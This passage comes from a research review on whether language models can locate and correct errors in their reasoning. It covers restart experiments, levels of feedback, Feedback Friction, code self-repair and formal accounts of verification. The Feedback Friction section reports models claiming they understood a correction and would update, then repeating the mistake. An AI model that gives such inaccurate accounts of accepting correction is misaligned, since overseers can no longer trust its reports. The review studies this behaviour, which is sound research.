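The experiment closest to the restart control uses puzzles, where a program can locate the error exactly. In *REPOT* (Mazaheri, 2026), models wrote a short program that prints a list of moves for puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. A simulator then played the moves until it met an illegal one. In the "resume" condition, the model continued from the position just before that move, and its prompt included the legal moves and the error message. In the "retry" condition, it started the puzzle over without that information. Each method allowed at most two calls to the model. The table gives the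 percentage of puzzles solved.

| Model | First attempt | Retry | Resume | Resume minus retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, with reasoning | 86.3 | 96.6 | 96.9 | +0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, with reasoning | 81.3 | 84.1 | 87.7 | +3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.1 | 87.5 | 86.1 | −1.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, no reasoning | 58.7 | 68.0 | 61.4 | −6.6 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 49.2 | 54.2 | 69.2 | +15.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 48.3 | 59.2 | 62.5 | +3.3 |
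| Qwen 3.6 35B | 55.0 | 61.7 | 58.3 | −3.4 |
| Nemotron-3 Nano 30B | 25.8 | 34.2 | 10.8 | −23.4 |

Resuming did significantly better than starting over for Gemini and Gemma, and significantly worse for GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning and for Nemotron. The other four differences were within sampling noise. Giving the model the exact error location therefore did not reliably beat starting over with the same number of calls. Mazaheri found that resuming did better where the failed plans had longer valid beginnings, and suggests that a fresh start helps a weaker model escape a bad commitment. This makes sense for puzzles, because a legal move can still be a poor one, so the first illegal move may come well after the plan went wrong.

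Mazaheri ran every method at temperature 0, which favours resuming in this comparison because a retry may have differed little from the first attempt. On the 112 puzzles where Gemini's first attempt failed under both methods, retrying solved 3.6% and resuming solved 17.9%. Retrying at a higher temperature might have narrowed that gap.

In another experiment, Mazaheri followed a correct plan for about a third of its length, inserted one wrong move and asked a model to take over. With only an error message, Gemini recovered in 20.7% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 3.1%. Resuming from the verified position raised these rates to 80.7% and 59.6%, and starting over with the same information raised them further, to 82.4% and 94.5%. Mazaheri concludes that the information at the point of failure matters more than resuming from that point. But the restarted models may simply have been solving the puzzle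 in the ordinary way, since their success rates are not far from the 81.3% and 86.3% that the two models achieved on a first attempt in the main test. Restarting them without the extra information would test this.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) compared continuing with restarting on competition maths problems, but without labels for errors. Two small open models each attempted 89 problems, giving 178 problem-model pairs. Bulut cut each trace at various points, sampled continuations, and compared them with fresh attempts allowed the same total number of tokens, including those in the retained prefix. Continuing did better in all nine cases where the budgets matched exactly, with a median advantage of 31 points. These cases were far from typical, because Bulut had picked them from traces whose long prefixes already led to high success rates.

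Giving restarts more tokens removed most of the advantage. In the group of 13 cases that included those nine, restarts of up to 8,192 tokens reached the same 75% success threshold in 11. Across all 178 pairs, only one met Bulut's test for a prefix whose value fresh computation could not replace. These results suggest that a good prefix mostly reduces the computation needed to reach a right answer, and seldom leads to one the model could not have reached otherwise. The reduction may be greater after a failed attempt than these figures suggest, because the model has already generated the prefix.

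Where a trace is cut still strongly affects whether the model reaches a right answer. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) cut failed traces by Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, at ten evenly spaced points and sampled 16 continuations from each. In the plotted traces, continuations from early cuts often succeeded, but the success rate dropped sharply at some point and stayed low. Samanta and colleagues similarly found that models reached a right answer two to four times as often from a clean prefix as from one that still contained the error.

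Both results are good reasons not to cut too late, but neither shows that the steps before the error are worth keeping, because an early cut is close to a full restart and a prefix with no steps counts as clean. Samanta and colleagues leave open whether their method, which has a model find the step to cut at, is genuine self-correction or well-organised resampling.

Equal compute is a demanding standard for correction methods in general. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) reports that none of the methods it tested did significantly better than repeated sampling with the same number of generated tokens, and that they did significantly worse in six comparisons. In all six, the model had to judge or rewrite its own output, so these results are weak evidence about correction when the model is given the true error location.

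Information from outside the model can affect how well it repairs errors. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026), models repaired their own programs over up to five attempts, with error feedback after each failure. Three of the four models did at least as well this way as with five independent samples, and all four used 11% to 54% fewer tokens. An error report often points towards the fault, but it is not the same as a label on the first wrong step.

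None of these comparisons separates the effect of knowing where the error is from the effect of knowing that the answer is wrong. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer, using GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. In every condition, the model saw the problem and a wrong solution. It corrected 16.9% of the solutions when told only that they were incorrect. Hints from a trained detector about which step or which words were suspect raised this to 19.1% and 19.9%, respectively, and the true error spans apparently raised it to 20.3%. If so, the true location added only 3.4 points when the model had already been told the solution was wrong and could rewrite all of it. That is far less than the 7 to 24 points between true and random locations in the 2023 experiment, where PaLM 2 had to keep everything before the chosen step.

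## Experiments that vary how much the feedback says

A checker can report things other than an error's location. For the word-sorting trace that lost "hypochlorite", feedback could range from a single word to a rewritten step, and each more detailed level would leave the model less to work out.

| Feedback | Example | What the model still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "The reasoning is wrong." | Which step is faulty, what is wrong with it, and what should replace it |
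| Location | "The first mistake is in Thought 4." | What is wrong with Thought 4 and what should replace it |
| Location and explanation | "Thought 4 leaves out a word." | What the full order should be |
| Suggested repair | "In Thought 4, hypochlorite should come second." | How to finish from there |

A verdict of "wrong" is more useful when fewer answers are possible. On a question with four options, it leaves three, and a model told "wrong" three times can find the right answer by elimination. On AIME, an American maths competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, it leaves 999. The location of an error doesn't rule out any final answers, but it shows the model how much of its work it can keep.

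In practice, feedback rarely belongs to just one level. An explanation usually implies a location, though a complaint such as "you forgot something" describes a fault without locating it. Most experiments therefore compare a verdict alone with some mixture of the other levels.

### From "wrong" to "here is the fix"

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) compared three levels of feedback on planted errors. They started with 500 hard questions, including software problems, maths and logic puzzles, and answers to them by o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. Gemini 3 Flash then made four faulty versions of each answer. It swapped a cause with its effect, deleted an essential detail, replaced a name or number, or reversed a logical condition. It also wrote three short replies to each faulty answer in the style of a hurried user. One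 gave the fix ("You put < instead of >"), one pointed out the problem ("Check your if statement") and one only objected ("Nope").

Gemini 3 Flash itself and Qwen3-8B, a small open model, revised the faulty answers. In the baseline condition, the models received a request for a better response, with no mention that the answer contained an error. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revision had fixed the planted error. The table gives the percentage of errors fixed.

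| Model | No feedback | "Wrong" | What the problem is | How to fix it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3 | 89.7 | 92.8 | 95.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.2 | 59.5 | 65.9 | 80.8 |

(The paper's main text gives lower figures for Qwen3-8B, 42.7% without feedback and 77.9% with the fix.)

More informative feedback helped both models, especially the weaker one. Qwen3-8B gained about 10 points when told that an error existed, another 6 when told what it was, and 15 more when told the fix. Gemini had little room to improve because it fixed 86% of the errors without any hint that there was one. These errors were easy to repair in one respect, because the rest of the answer was sound and a single edit often sufficed. When a model makes its own mistake, several later steps may depend on it.

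The small differences between feedback levels are uncertain. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested the two weaker kinds of feedback on only 400 faulty answers, against 2,000 for the other conditions, and sampling alone could produce gaps of about 3 points like those in Gemini's row. In a separate breakdown by error type, Gemini was about 5 points less likely to fix a swapped cause and effect when told only "wrong", but that may also be chance.

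The middle level doesn't isolate location either. "Check your if statement" gives a location, but "I think you mixed up cause and effect" describes the error and leaves the model to find it.

Qwen3-8B failed to fix almost a fifth of the errors even when the feedback contained the fix, so locating or diagnosing the error cannot have been the obstacle in those cases. Some of these failures may be revisions that introduced new errors, since the judge also checked for those.

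Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,000 pieces of negative feedback from real conversations. They excluded complaints about taste or personal circumstances, which left just under half of the feedback. Gemini resolved 70% of the issues without seeing the feedback and 89% with it, while Qwen3-8B went from 26% to 53%. The gains are similar to those on planted errors, but the evidence is weaker. People who checked a sample of the judge's decisions mostly agreed with it on the planted errors (Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement), but much less on the real conversations (0.24). When a user had said only that something was wrong, the judge had no correct version to compare with the revision.

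The method of judging can also hide the benefit of feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare pairs of revisions without seeing the feedback. When Gemini 3 Flash revised answers containing planted errors, the judge preferred the revision written without feedback in 37.8% of pairs and the revision written with feedback in 27.2%, and called the rest ties. Among pairs in which only the revision written with feedback fixed the error, the judge chose that revision in 54.6% of cases, and in 34.0% of the equivalent pairs from real conversations. Revisions written without feedback contained proportionally more changes to tone and formatting, which seem to have influenced the judge's choices.

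Models also had more trouble recognising, as judges, errors that they could not fix without help. Gemini 3 Flash compared pairs of revisions by Qwen3-8B, one made with feedback and one without, where only the one with feedback had worked. It picked the right revision 87.7% of the time when Gemini could fix the same error by itself, and 72.2% when Gemini needed feedback. A model that judges feedback on its own mistakes is therefore likely to underrate the feedback it most needs.

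### Inaccurate explanations in code repair

Feedback on a planted error is usually accurate because its author knows what changed, whereas a model explaining its own failure has to work out what went wrong. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, measured how much inaccurate explanations hurt repair on programming problems, using models that are now old. A model writes a program, which is run against a set of tests. If it fails, a model reads the error message or the failing example and explains what went wrong, and the original model writes a repair. The experimenters varied only the explanation, keeping the failed program and the test result in every condition.

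GPT-4 did little better when it repaired programs using its own explanations of their failures than when it wrote new ones. On APPS, a set of programming challenges, ten programs with one repair each succeeded 1.05 times as often as 20 new programs. Two programs with ten repairs each did slightly worse than 22 new ones. Explanations from a stronger model helped much more. When GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 explained why Code Llama's programs failed, or GPT-4 explained why GPT-3.5's did, repair beat both writing new programs and repair using the weaker model's own explanations at every budget.

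Olausson and colleagues wanted to test GPT-4 with better explanations than its own, so they recruited 16 people to explain why 40 of its programs failed. Each program received two explanations, and GPT-4 wrote 25 repairs from each one. The table gives the percentage of repairs that passed the tests.

| Source of explanation | Introductory | Interview | Competition | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
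| GPT-4 | 42.6 | 19.3 | 3.7 | 33.3 |
| People | 62.2 | 45.7 | 14.7 | 52.6 |

Only 2 of the 80 human explanations contained code or pseudocode, so GPT-4 was not simply copying solutions. The clearest difference between the human explanations and GPT-4's was accuracy. Olausson and colleagues judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations to be obviously inaccurate, against 7 of the human ones. People also proposed large changes to a program somewhat more often, and they sometimes said they were unsure, which GPT-4 never did.

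A rough calculation suggests that accuracy could explain most of the gap. If no repair based on an inaccurate explanation worked, repairs based on accurate ones would have succeeded about 56% of the time with GPT-4's explanations and 58% with people's. That assumption is probably too strong, since a model can fix a program despite a bad explanation. GPT-4's accurate explanations may also have been concentrated on easier programs, so people could still have been better at explaining the hard ones.

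Poor diagnosis was a large obstacle for GPT-4, but it was not the only one. By the same calculation, more than 40% of repairs failed after a human explanation that looked correct, even on that favourable assumption. On competition problems, 85% of repairs from human explanations failed.

### Feedback Friction

Giving the author of the feedback the right answer should remove most bad explanations. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, did this to see whether models could then correct everything. A solver model answers a question and, if it is wrong, receives feedback and tries again. Its prompt contains all its earlier answers and the feedback on them. The loop runs for up to ten rounds and stops at a right answer, so accuracy can only rise. Jiang and colleagues compared three types of feedback:

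- Binary feedback only tells the solver that its answer is incorrect.
- Self-generated reflective feedback comes from the solver model, which receives the right answer and, if the dataset has one, a full solution. It then writes advice on the failed attempt.
- Strong-model reflective feedback comes from GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, with the same information.

The nine tasks covered competition maths (AIME 2024 and MATH-500), factual questions (TriviaQA and PopQA), multiple-choice questions (MMLU, MMLU Pro and the graduate-level science set GPQA), and multiplication of five-digit numbers in base 10 and base 16. The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the latter with and without extended thinking. All the models date from late 2024 or early 2025.

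A filter replaced the right answer with "[masked]" wherever it appeared in the feedback. For ordinary multiplication, the filter also hid the partial products, because the solver would otherwise only have had to add them up. The feedback could still describe steps of the correct solution.

Richer feedback helped a great deal. With advice from GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME and 96.5% on GPQA, which was 26.7 and 10.6 points more than with binary feedback. The smaller Llama 4 Scout gained 33.3 and 13.1 points, and Llama 3.3 gained 26.7 and 6.6. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so Maverick's gain there is eight problems. Compared with binary feedback, richer feedback cut Maverick's failures by half on AIME and by three quarters on GPQA.

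The feedback model was instructed to identify the wrong steps or explain how to reach the right answer, so its feedback could contain the location of an error, an explanation, part of a repair, or all three. These gains therefore don't measure the value of the location alone. For factual questions and most multiple-choice questions, the model had no worked solution and had to base its feedback on the final answer.

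Accuracy usually rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. Jiang and colleagues compared each model's accuracy with a target, the accuracy it would reach if it fully used the feedback. They set this target below 100% to allow for flawed feedback. After ten rounds, the best models were still 15–25% below the target on AIME and 3–8% below it on GPQA. On base-16 multiplication, no model exceeded 20% accuracy.

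To find out why, they had o4-mini, another OpenAI reasoning model, classify the questions that the two versions of Claude never solved. The table gives the percentages of these failures that o4-mini attributed to poor feedback and to resistance to feedback, meaning that Claude did not use feedback that was clear and accurate. It attributed the rest, at most 7.4%, to other causes.

| Task | Claude 3.7: resistance | Claude 3.7: poor feedback | With thinking: resistance | With thinking: poor feedback |
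|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| GPQA | 100.0 | 0.0 | 85.7 | 14.3 |
| TriviaQA | 72.4 | 25.0 | 71.7 | 28.3 |
| MMLU Pro | 64.6 | 28.0 | 62.8 | 30.8 |

Resistance therefore accounted for 62.8% to 100% of the remaining failures, though the 100% figures cover few questions, at least on AIME. Two people who checked samples agreed with o4-mini's classification 96% of the time.

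### Possible causes of resistance

Jiang and colleagues tested several explanations for this resistance and found little support for most of them. Results did not differ consistently between questions about obscure subjects and questions about popular ones, as measured by visits to their Wikipedia pages. Longer calculations did not bring more resistance either, since Llama 4 Scout improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit. The models also failed on different questions. Of the questions that at least one of the three Llama models never solved, the share that none of the three solved was 6.9% on GPQA and 35.7% on AIME.

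The evidence on confidence is less consistent. One version of the *Feedback Friction* abstract lists overconfidence among the causes that the experiments ruled out, while the version in the NeurIPS proceedings states that confidence predicts resistance to feedback. The conflict probably comes from measuring confidence in two ways. The average probability that a model gave to the tokens of its first answer predicted later improvement poorly. Semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning over repeated samples, predicted it better. Feedback corrected almost none of the wrong answers when 50 sampled answers nearly all agreed, but it corrected 40–80% when they varied widely.

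This second result may be partly circular, because the paper describes sampling the 50 answers after the model had received the feedback. A model that gives the same wrong answer 50 times after being corrected is already resisting the feedback, so low entropy at that point partly describes the resistance it is meant to explain.

Asking the models about the feedback did not help predict whether they would resist it. More than 95% of the time they said they understood it, and more than 96% of the time they said they would update their view, but they often repeated the mistake. An overseer therefore learns very little from a model saying it has accepted a correction.

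Jiang and colleagues also tried to make the model's answers more varied. Raising the temperature by 0.15 each round barely helped. They then combined this with drawing 25 answers per round and discarding any that the model had already got wrong. This raised accuracy on both multiple-choice and open questions but still fell short of the target. The experimenters' filter also does part of the solver's task, because it removes previous wrong answers when the model repeats them.

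### Resistance, poor feedback and problems that are too hard

Resistance explains the models' uncorrected errors on GPQA better than poor feedback or hard problems do. Each question has four options, so a solver that never repeated a rejected option would have the right answer by its fourth attempt, without knowing any science. Llama 4 Maverick had up to ten rounds of binary feedback and finished at about 86%. On most of the remaining questions, it must have kept choosing options that the prompt had already marked as wrong. Jiang and colleagues observed this directly on multiple-choice questions, where models tended to stay with one or two options over many rounds.

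The objection is stronger for tasks where elimination isn't possible. In base-16 multiplication, the feedback left the partial products visible and hid only the final sum. Even a solver that used this feedback perfectly still had to add long numbers in base 16, and an error there looks more like a lack of skill than a failure to change course. Similarly, when a human explanation of a competition program correctly calls for, say, a different algorithm, GPT-4 still has to write that algorithm.

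The classification of failures cannot reliably separate these causes. From the text of the attempts, o4-mini had to decide whether a problem was beyond the model's knowledge or the model had not followed the feedback, which were separate categories in its prompt. A model that tries to follow advice and fails may produce much the same text as one that ignores it. Claude 3.7 probably could not have solved every AIME problem it missed, so "resistance" there probably includes some inability.

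Some feedback that counted as good was not very helpful. In one published example of resistance, Llama 4 Scout is asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution and answers wheat, citing the work of the agronomist Norman Borlaug. The feedback is to review the historical timeline and find the crop that came first. Scout answers wheat again. It could have inferred that wheat was wrong, but the feedback contained no fact that made another crop more plausible, and a person who knew about Borlaug might well have given the same reply.

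These models therefore had trouble correcting errors as well as finding them, but the share of failures due to resistance is probably lower than the published percentages. When a model failed to follow a piece of advice, a better test would ask it to carry out that step in a fresh prompt, without its old answers. If it succeeded, the old answers had probably interfered, and if it failed, the step was too hard.

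Jiang and colleagues kept all of the old answers in view, which may have affected the results. Backtracking removes the faulty step, so the model can't copy it, which may partly explain why the error's true location helped PaLM 2 so much in the 2023 experiment. To respond to feedback, a model has to connect a comment with its earlier work and give up an answer to which it still assigns a high probability.

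### The value of a location alone

Of these experiments, only the one in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* adds the error's true location, and nothing else, to a bare verdict. The gain is apparently 3.4 points. The paper treats the true spans as an upper bound on what locating errors can achieve, but the bound applies only to hints of this kind. A method that deletes the marked passage, or keeps the steps before it fixed, could correct more with the same information.

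This small gain is plausible for a weak model such as GPT-4o-mini, because knowing which line is wrong helps only a solver that can work out what the line should have been. The planted-error results are consistent with this, since Qwen3-8B gained more from being told the fix than from being told what the problem was. A stronger model might gain more from being told the location because it can correct the line itself, or gain less because it would have found the error anyway, as Gemini usually did.

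Li's hints came from the models' own guesses at the faulty step, and Li suggests repeating the experiment with locations that people have annotated. Test sets such as ProcessBench already contain these labels. A full comparison would give one model the same wrong solutions with four kinds of feedback in turn: a verdict, a location, an explanation and a repair. It would test each kind both with the faulty steps left in the prompt and with them deleted.

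## Formal accounts of why locating is hard

In several of the experiments so far, models located errors less often than they corrected them. Part of that difference comes from the tasks and would appear with almost any checker. False alarms accumulate over a long trace, an error can become apparent later than the step where it occurs, and locations are scored more strictly than corrections. An older argument from computer science gives a reason to expect the opposite, since checking a solution is often easier than finding one.

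### False alarms add up over a long trace

Consider a checker that reads a trace one step at a time and reports the first step it judges wrong. Suppose it rejects a correct step with probability $p$ and the first wrong step with probability $r$, and that its verdicts on different steps are independent. To name an error at step $k$, it has to pass the $k-1$ correct steps before it and then reject step $k$, which happens with probability

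$$(1-p)^{k-1}\,r.$$

With $p = 0.05$, $r = 0.8$ and $k = 10$, this is $0.95^9 \times 0.8$, or about 0.50. The checker looks respectable on any single step, but it names an error at step 10 only half the time. In 37% of such traces it has already stopped at a correct step, and in the other 13% it reaches the error and passes it. A sound trace of 20 steps gets through with probability $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. To pass 90% of those traces, the checker would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.5% per step. (On this model, GPT-4's false alarms on the bracket traces of BIG-Bench Mistake correspond to roughly 1% per step without written reasoning and 8% with it.)

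The independence assumption is doubtful. False alarms may cluster in certain traces, perhaps because those traces have an unusual style. Suppose the checker never raises a false alarm on half of the traces and wrongly rejects 10% of the correct steps in the other half. The average rate is still 5%, but now 56% of sound 20-step traces pass, and the checker locates an error at step 10 in 55% of cases. Dependence can also lower the pass rate. A checker that rejects exactly one step in every sound 20-step trace, because its prompt suggests there is an error, has the same average rate but passes none of those traces.

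Dependence also weakens the obvious remedy of checking more than once. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) models a system that checks an answer repeatedly and returns it only if every check accepts it. In one example, half of the answers are wrong before checking, and each check accepts a wrong answer 30% of the time. With independent checks, only 0.2% of the answers that pass five checks would be wrong. This rises to 4.7% if the verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. Wrong answers that pass the early checks tend to be ones the checker misses, so later checks add little.

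False rejections build up too. In another of Han's examples, a check accepts 67% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones on average, yet after enough checks nearly every surviving answer is wrong, because the answers that almost always pass are mostly wrong. Han's model concerns whole answers, so it applies to steps only by analogy, but repeated checks of a single step could easily all miss the same error.

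A binary search would avoid some of the accumulation. Once an error appears in a trace, every longer prefix also contains it, so a checker can judge the first half of the trace, then repeat the search in whichever half must contain the error. A 20-step trace needs at most five such judgments. If each were right 95% of the time, independently, the search would succeed about 77% of the time, wherever the error was. But each judgment would cover many steps, so it would probably be less accurate than a judgment on one step.

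Training may also lower the false-alarm rate enough to make long traces manageable. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) analyses how many labelled traces a learner needs before it can check steps reliably. In its framework, the number grows only with the logarithm of the trace length. The result applies to idealised learners checking new traces similar to their training traces, but it means that the accumulation of false alarms is not a fixed limit on what a checker can do.

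### Where an error occurs and where it shows

The calculation above assumes that a checker can judge each step from the steps before it. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) makes the same assumption in a formal model of learning to check. The learner receives a problem and a partial trace whose earlier steps are all correct, and it judges only the last step. Accepting a wrong step is a soundness mistake, and any location the learner names afterwards will be too late. Rejecting a correct step is a completeness mistake, and the location it names will be too early.

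A wrong step can look acceptable when it appears and cause visible trouble only later. Suppose a price rises by 20%, then falls by 20%, and ends at £96, and the problem asks for the starting price. A model writes:

- Step 1: The rise and the fall cancel out, so the price started at £96.
- Step 2: After the rise, it was 96 × 1.2 = £115.20.
- Step 3: After the fall, it was 115.20 × 0.8 = £92.16.

The right answer is £100, and the error is in Step 1. Steps 2 and 3 are accurate calculations from a wrong starting point, and the conflict with the £96 in the problem appears only at Step 3. A checker that accepted Step 1 would report Step 3 as the error and score zero for localization.

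Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, call these two places the origin of an error and its exposure. They define two signals for each step. Incoming support, $I_i$, is 1 if the problem and the earlier steps support step $i$, and 0 otherwise. Outgoing compatibility, $O_i$, is 1 if step $i$ is a valid basis for step $i+1$. A checker that sees only the prefix stops at the first failure of incoming support, whereas the exposure point is the earliest step at which either signal fails:

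$$\tau_{\text{seq}} = \min\{i : I_i = 0\}, \qquad \tau_{\text{exp}} = \min\{i : I_i = 0 \text{ or } O_i = 0\}.$$

The value is infinite if no step fails, and the last step always counts as compatible because nothing follows it.

The first theorem is that $\tau_{\text{exp}}$ never comes later than $\tau_{\text{seq}}$ and sometimes comes earlier. This follows from the definitions, since any step that fails the incoming test also counts towards exposure. The second theorem is that no rule based on incoming support alone can find $\tau_{\text{exp}}$ in every trace. The proof uses two traces in which every step has incoming support. In the first, step 1 clashes with step 2, and in the second, every step fits the next. A rule based on incoming support alone gets the same signals from both traces, so it must give the same output for both, but $\tau_{\text{exp}}$ is step 1 in the first trace and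 infinite in the second.

A shorter version of the price example shows how the second signal can help. Suppose that after Step 1 the model calculates both changes at once, as 96 × 1.2 × 0.8 = £92.16. This contradicts Step 1, because the price would still be £96 if the changes cancelled out. A checker that had accepted Step 1 could now reject it by comparing the two steps. In the three-step version the comparison doesn't help, because Step 2 follows from Step 1 and Step 3 follows from Step 2.

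The theorems prove less than the paper's title might suggest. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems concern where an error is exposed, not where it originates. The theorems also rely on a notion of "support" that is weaker than correctness. A checker that never misjudged a step, given the problem and the steps before it, would always find the first error without looking ahead. The exposure point can also fall too early. If step 4 is sound and step 5 does not follow from it, the conflict counts against step 4 even though the error is in step 5.

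Wang and colleagues therefore add a stage that traces the exposure back to an origin. Their method, PRO, needs no training and works as follows:

1. A model tests each block of reasoning for incoming support and outgoing compatibility.
2. Where only the outgoing test fails, the model splits the two neighbouring blocks into smaller units and checks again.
3. The first failure that survives becomes an anchor. The model then proposes candidate origins from the whole trace, up to five including the anchor.
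4. The model rewrites each candidate and tests whether the rewritten version removes the inconsistency.
5. The model ranks the candidates and names one as the first error.

They compared PRO with GoV, a method that checks blocks using only the prefix. They tested both methods on the 400 grade-school traces in ProcessBench and on 450 medical traces, half of them with a planted error. The table gives F1 scores calculated from the accuracies they report.

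| Model | Maths: GoV | Maths: PRO | Medical: GoV | Medical: PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 79.3 | 79.1 | 41.2 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 82.1 | 83.2 | 42.5 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 86.8 | 87.4 | 43.0 | 45.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.1 | 80.1 | 21.8 | 41.3 |

The average gain is about 0.6 points in maths and 10 points in medicine. With PRO, all four models also accepted fewer of the correct medical traces, by 2 to 11 points, so they may have found some of the errors simply because they objected more readily. On a third task, summing triangles of numbers with Llama 3.3, PRO scored 1 point below GoV at depth 2 and 10 points above it at depth 8. This fits the idea that errors spread further in longer traces. But longer traces also give a forward-only checker more chances to raise a false alarm, and the experiment does not separate these two explanations.

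Removing parts of the method gave less favourable results. With Qwen2.5-32B on the maths traces, leaving out the outgoing test cut F1 from 79.1 to 69.3, but GoV reached 79.3 without that test. Keeping the outgoing test but dropping the final ranking gave 57.8, which was worse than the 68.6 with all three main parts removed. In this method, then, an exposure point helps only if the method also traces it back to the origin.

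### One right location and many right corrections

Localization has a single right output, while a correction can take any valid route to the answer. For example, a model could validly correct the price problem by setting up an equation, by checking that £100 works, or by multiplying the two changes to get 0.96.

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the general effect with a dartboard, which gets easier to hit as it gets bigger but may not get easier to outline exactly. If $S$ is the set of possible outputs and $A$ the set of correct ones, a random search takes $|S|/|A|$ attempts on average to find a correct output. Localization on a ten-step trace has eleven possible outputs, including "no error", so a random guess is right 9% of the time. For correction, the chance rate might be one in three on a multiple-choice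 question with one option already excluded, or close to zero on a question with an open numerical answer. The same raw score can therefore reflect very different amounts of skill.

Near misses also count differently, since naming the step just before the error scores zero but still leaves a clean prefix for backtracking. False alarms are another example. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) models a loop that checks and repairs each step of a task as it goes. Let $s$ be the probability that a step is right at first, $m$ the share of caught errors that the loop mends, and $b$ the share of false alarms after which it breaks a correct step. With $p$ and $r$ as before, the probability that a step is right after checking is

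$$s' = s(1 - pb) + (1-s)\,r\,m,$$

and the loop helps if $(1-s)\,r\,m > s\,p\,b$. Take the checker from the false-alarm calculation, with $p = 0.05$ and $r = 0.8$, and suppose that $s = 0.95$, $m = 0.5$ and $b = 0.2$. A ten-step task then succeeds about 67% of the time, up from 60% without the loop. The same checker would miss half of all errors at step 10 in a localization test. Most of its false alarms do no harm here because the loop usually redoes the correct step correctly.

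The raw scores in the 2023 study cannot establish whether locating or correcting errors is harder, because they come from different models and different selections of traces, and their chance rates differ. They could misleadingly suggest that locating is easier, since GPT-4's best localization accuracy was about 53% and PaLM 2's highest correction rate on any task was 44%.

Having models choose among candidate repairs instead of writing their own might equalise the chance rates, but it would introduce other problems, such as models picking the right repair from the options alone. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to answer multiple-choice questions using only the options, and it reached 41% on the ten-option test MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives 10%. It seems better to keep the two scores as they are, supply a perfect location or a perfect repair, and compare how much each raises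 the final accuracy.

### The generation-verification gap

There is also good formal support for the contrary expectation that checking is easier than solving. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) treats a solution as a path through a graph whose links are valid deductions. A model has to find a complete path from the premises to the conclusion to solve the problem, but it only has to test the links in a given path to check a solution. In Sudoku, for example, anyone can check a finished grid, but solving a large puzzle can take enormous computation.

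Whether solving a problem is harder than checking an answer depends on the problem. Chandak and colleagues point out that anyone who can solve a problem with a single right answer can also check an answer to it, by solving the problem and comparing. When there are many right answers, producing one may be easier than checking one. For example, it is easy to draw two graphs with different structures, because giving them different numbers of edges is enough, but deciding whether two arbitrary graphs have the same structure can be hard.

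A model may also learn to check without learning to solve. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that this can happen in models that score a response by how much more probable it has become since training began. Such a model can score right responses above wrong ones by a fixed margin while its probability of writing a right response rises by at most a constant factor, so a tiny probability stays tiny. The theorem shows that such a model can exist, not how often ordinary training produces one.

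To measure the difference in practice, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define a generation-verification gap. A model $f$ writes many answers, and a checker $g$, which may be the same model, scores them. Let $J(f)$ be the accuracy of all the answers and $J(f_g)$ the accuracy after filtering or reweighting them by the checker's scores. Then

$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f_g) - J(f).$$

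Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, and the checker accepts 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. About 77% of the accepted answers are right, so the gap is 17 points. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gap by the room for improvement on each question. Here that room is 40 points, so the relative gap is 0.43.

Even a weak checker can produce a positive gap. The one in this example passes four in ten wrong answers and never has to locate an error. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses an even looser definition, under which a gap exists if choosing one of several answers is more accurate than a single attempt. Majority voting meets that definition on three of the paper's datasets, although it doesn't involve inspecting the reasoning. A model can therefore have a generation-verification gap and still be poor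 at locating errors.

Song and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024 that had been pretrained to predict text but not trained further. On grade-school and competition maths, the smallest models had no gap or a negative one with nearly every checking method. When models wrote out their reasoning before giving a score, the medium and large ones had positive gaps, and the relative gap grew with the computation used in training. With the same checker, the gap shrank as the model writing the answers became stronger.

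Two other tasks show that formal difficulty is a poor guide to what a model can do. Checking a Sudoku solution is formally easier than solving the puzzle, but on 288 small puzzles only the largest models gained substantially from filtering their own answers. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering raised this by 17 points, while the 7B version gained nothing. Song and colleagues suggest that models had probably seen many examples of checked maths in training but few of checked Sudoku. On trivia questions, where a model that does not know a fact has little to check an answer against, the gain was below one point for every model in the comparison.

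### When checking a step means solving the problem

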